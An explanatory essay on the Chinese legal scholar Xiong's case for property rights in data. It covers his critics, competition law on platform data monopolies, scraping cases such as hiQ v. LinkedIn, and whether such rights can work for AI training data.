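Zhou thought the Twenty Data Measures of 2022 should end the theoretical argument because they played down ownership and emphasised use. He cited a commentary by Xiong on the website of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body. Xiong had also welcomed the move away from ownership, but he saw it as a new basis for building data property.

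The argument continued in July 2026, when *Academic Monthly* published Ran Gaoran's *财产制度的演化与博弈* ("The Evolution and Game of Property Systems"). Ran, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, proposes replacing the single owner with a group of stakeholders, and broad rights to exclude others with rights to particular uses. The content of these rights would vary with the form, scale and scarcity of the data. Raw data open to everyone might need no exclusive rights, while a dataset someone paid to clean might need more protection.

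Ran's approach could avoid restricting access to data that costs nothing to share. But strangers would find it harder to know what they may do with a dataset, since they can't easily tell how scarce it is or how much work went into it. Xiong wants strangers to have a simple rule because it would avoid this problem.

No national statute had settled the question by July 2026, when the registration guidelines came out. The legislature had meanwhile strengthened conduct regulation through the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Since October 2025 it has barred businesses from using improper means, such as fraud, coercion or getting round technical protections, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. This helps a holder against a dishonest rival, but it doesn't create a right to license, mortgage or recover data. The haulier could now show a bankruptcy administrator a registration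 certificate, but a court would still have to decide whether the certificate entitled it to the records.

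## What has he argued about platforms and AI?

Xiong's scheme gives the widest rights to whoever first collects the data, and the largest collectors are platforms such as search engines and online marketplaces. A right that stops others from copying a small weather company's data would also protect a company that already dominates its market. Xiong would keep the property right in both cases and rely on competition law, the law against cartels and abuse of market power, to restrain the dominant company.

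In their jointly written book, *Competition law and policy in digital markets*, Ioannidou and Xiong (2025) compare how the European Union and China apply competition law to digital markets. They also propose additional regulatory tools. Oxford University Press published the book in March 2025. Maria Ioannidou is a reader in competition law at Queen Mary University of London and sat on the board of Greece's competition authority from 2019 to 2022.

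One question in *Competition Law and Policy in Digital Markets* is whether competition law can fill gaps in regulation or whether other tools would work better. The EU has already adopted another tool, the Digital Markets Act, which places duties on a short list of very large platforms without requiring proof of abuse. The largest search engines, for example, must share search data with rivals on fair terms. China relies more on its Anti-Monopoly Law, which legislators amended in 2022 to bar dominant firms from using data and algorithms to abuse their position.

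### When is a data advantage a monopoly?

Xiong's view of data monopoly is clearest in his 2023 article with He Juan. Some opponents of data property fear that it would help big internet companies become monopolies. Xiong and He agree that the danger deserves attention, because platforms that get data first find it easier to dominate a market and can then harm competitors and consumers. But they distinguish the everyday meaning of monopoly from the legal one. Only the company that runs a taxi app has a full record of the app's trips. People might call that a monopoly, but the company breaks competition law only if it has power over a market and abuses that power.

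As examples of abuse, Xiong and He give discriminatory pricing and "choose one of two" demands, in which a platform makes merchants stop selling through its rivals. In 2021 China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for such demands. The regulator punished Alibaba for pressuring merchants but left it in control of its own sales data, a distinction Xiong and He would also make.

Xiong and He defend this high threshold on the ground that courts generally do more damage to the market by condemning a harmless practice than by allowing a harmful one. They therefore think courts should apply the definition of monopoly strictly and tolerate some anticompetitive conduct.

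The argument comes from Frank Easterbrook, a Chicago law professor who later became a federal judge. In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), he reasoned that a monopolist's high prices attract new competitors, who gradually undo the harm. He thought a mistaken ban lasts longer because it becomes a precedent and stops other firms from using a practice that might have helped their customers.

A court that sees a 60 per cent chance that a practice is harmful should condemn it if a wrongful ban is as bad as a wrongful acquittal. If a wrongful ban is twice as bad, the court should allow the practice unless the chance of harm is above two-thirds. The result depends on how much worse a wrongful ban is, and Xiong and He offer no estimate for data markets.

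They also cite Jonathan Baker's *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* (2015), although it criticises how American conservatives use this reasoning. Baker accepts that courts should weigh both mistakes, but he argues that conservatives exaggerate how reliably new competitors appear and forget that a mistaken acquittal also sets a precedent, which encourages other firms to copy the harmful practice.

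Baker's criticism is especially strong when applied to data. A navigation app with more users gets more traffic reports, which improve its routes and attract still more users, so a newcomer may never catch up. Xiong and He themselves say that an early lead in data makes dominance more likely, which is a reason to expect harmful practices to last. Easterbrook's point about precedent is also weaker in China, where an ordinary judgment does not bind later courts as it does in the United States. Caution about condemning new business practices may still be wise, but Xiong and He needed to defend it with evidence about Chinese platforms.

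### Making a dominant firm deal

If a dominant firm does abuse its data advantage, Xiong and He would sometimes require it to deal with people it has turned away. They rely on Article 494 of the Civil Code, which prevents a party with a legal duty to contract from refusing a reasonable request. They would impose this remedy only where the abuse directly concerns trade in the data, so a marketplace that bullied its merchants would not have to license its sales records as punishment.

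They give one example of abuse in the data trade, from a case that the Beijing Intellectual Property Court accepted in 2022. A platform had gathered car-insurance data from many insurers and allegedly charged used-car dealers different prices for it. Dealers want such data because it can reveal that a car has been in a crash. The court had not yet ruled on the case when Xiong and He wrote.

The example is also hard to reconcile with their advice on pricing. They recommend individual prices elsewhere, because the same data is worth more to some buyers than to others and most buyers are professionals who can bargain. But a dealer who can get crash records from only one platform has little bargaining power. Courts would need a way to tell a reasonable individual price from an abusive one, and the article doesn't provide one.

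Article 494 does not help much with this, because it has no test of dominance and creates no general duty to trade. The duty must come from another law or an administrative regulation. The obvious candidate is the Anti-Monopoly Law, which forbids dominant firms from refusing to deal without good reason. A start-up would have to define the market, prove that the platform dominates it and show that the refusal was unjustified, and the two sides would still have to agree on a price. The start-up could run out of money long before then. This is a serious weakness in Xiong's position, since compulsory dealing is the main protection he offers against a platform that won't share.

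### Scraping between rivals

Xiong and He expect clear property rights to lead most firms to negotiate for a licence before scraping data. A firm that copied data on a large scale without consent would owe the holder roughly what a licence would have cost.

That is too optimistic if holders often fail to notice the copying. Suppose a licence costs 100,000 yuan, courts award the same amount in damages, and the holder catches half of all scrapers. A scraper would then pay 50,000 yuan on average, plus some legal costs, and may take the risk. Asking first would be cheaper only if courts awarded more than the licence fee or ordered scrapers to stop using what they took.

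Xiong and He treat the copying of data between Amap and Baidu Maps as implied consent that has become a business custom. The custom works because both firms have data worth copying. A new navigation app would have little to offer in return, so it might have to pay for data that the two leaders take from each other for free. Property rights could make this disadvantage more certain, but it already exists because courts can stop a newcomer's scraping under unfair-competition law.

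Other rivals cooperate and then fall out, as SF Express and Cainiao did over parcel-locker data in 2017. Xiong and He begin with the firms' cooperation agreement, although the dispute looks like a case for compulsory dealing, and would ask whether losing the data defeated the agreement's purpose. If it did, Cainiao could demand the data, and the question of what rights each firm had in it would arise only then.

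Under their approach, Cainiao would not have faced the difficulty of proving that SF was dominant. The approach does not help a platform that has no agreement with the data holder.

Xiong and He also cite *hiQ v. LinkedIn* in support, an American case about a start-up that copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. They write that, after five years, the courts decided that nobody may scrape public data on a large scale in breach of a user agreement with the data holder. Their sources for this are two posts by LinkedIn and a Chinese newspaper report.

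That is a fair account of how hiQ lost, but the rest of the case gives little support to property rights. In April 2022 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld a temporary order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ. The judges thought that copying public pages probably didn't break the federal anti-hacking law. They also observed that LinkedIn had no protected property interest in what its users had posted, because the users still owned their profiles. In November a trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The companies settled the next month, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

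The November ruling concerned a company that had agreed to LinkedIn's terms. It gave LinkedIn no new right against anyone who had never accepted them, which is the protection Xiong mainly wants from property. The ruling also slightly helps his opponents. Xiong and He complain that courts would hardly take a website's terms on data seriously if they judged scraping case by case, but the American judge enforced such terms without any property right in the data.

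Xiong and He claim that Chinese courts now largely agree that large-scale copying is wrong without consent or fair use, but *Dianping v. Baidu*, one of the judgments they cite, is more qualified. The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court ruled against Baidu because it had shown so many full Dianping reviews that users had little need to visit Dianping itself. Under that reasoning, large-scale copying that doesn't replace the original might be allowed.

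### Training data and AI

The 2023 article came out about six months after ChatGPT but does not discuss AI, and it is unclear whether Xiong has published his views on it since. His advisory work doesn't make this clearer. The internet regulator he advises also makes rules for generative AI, but the author note for Ioannidou and Xiong lists him in its expert group on the security of cloud-computing services.

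Other scholars have asked whether property rights in data can work for large language models, which power chatbots and learn from enormous collections of text. Li (2025), in *On Fair Use of Training Data for Large Language Models*, also analyses the problem through transaction costs, but is less favourable to such rights than Xiong. Li Mingxuan, who also teaches at Renmin, explains that developers get most training data by crawling public web pages and collecting open datasets. Both methods become legally riskier as the law gives data holders more protection.

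Li thinks developers can't solve this by buying licences, because there are too many holders and it is hard to trace whose data a developer has used. A developer that crawled a million websites and spent 1,000 yuan of staff time negotiating with each would spend a billion yuan before paying for any data, and most of the sites would add almost nothing to the model. Holders who can't tell whether a developer used their pages also can't charge for the use or sue over it. Li concludes that the market has failed and that the law should treat training as fair use, which would benefit society and generally leave the holders' market interests unharmed.

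This is a strong objection to Xiong and He's reliance on bargaining between professionals, because a carmaker can bargain for one city's traffic data, but an AI developer would have to bargain with the operators of a large part of the web.

Their version of fair use may be too narrow to cover AI training. It allows the online shopkeeper to copy reviews of similar shops because her use is small, puts no extra burden on the platform's systems and doesn't compete with it. AI training involves copying on a large scale, crawlers can slow a website down, and a chatbot may answer questions that people used to take to the site. A court could still extend fair use to training, but it would have to go well beyond the shopkeeper's case.

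Li's argument is weaker where a licensing market already exists. In 2024 Google agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to its posts. A rule that made all training free would put such income at risk. Property rights also work better for data that isn't on the open web. A developer that wants a factory's machine records must get them from the factory anyway, and clear rights would make the deal safer.

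In a second paper, *A Study of Rights Protection Path of Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data* (March 2026), Wei and Pan describe a deeper mismatch. They argue that the Twenty Data Measures follow a different logic from the one by which developers collect data, train models and generate content. An insurer that buys hail records has those records, whereas a developer uses text to adjust billions of numbers inside a model, and the finished model usually contains no separate set of records that a holder could ask to have back. The model then produces new text, and rights to hold, use and manage the original data don't settle who has a claim to that text.

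Wei and Pan nevertheless propose a new property right for developers in training data that is both lawful and original, partly to encourage investment in such data. But a developer would first have to show that it had obtained the data lawfully, and for text from a million websites that would again require a million licences or a broad rule on fair use. Xiong's two main articles on data came out before both papers, and he is not known to have replied to either.
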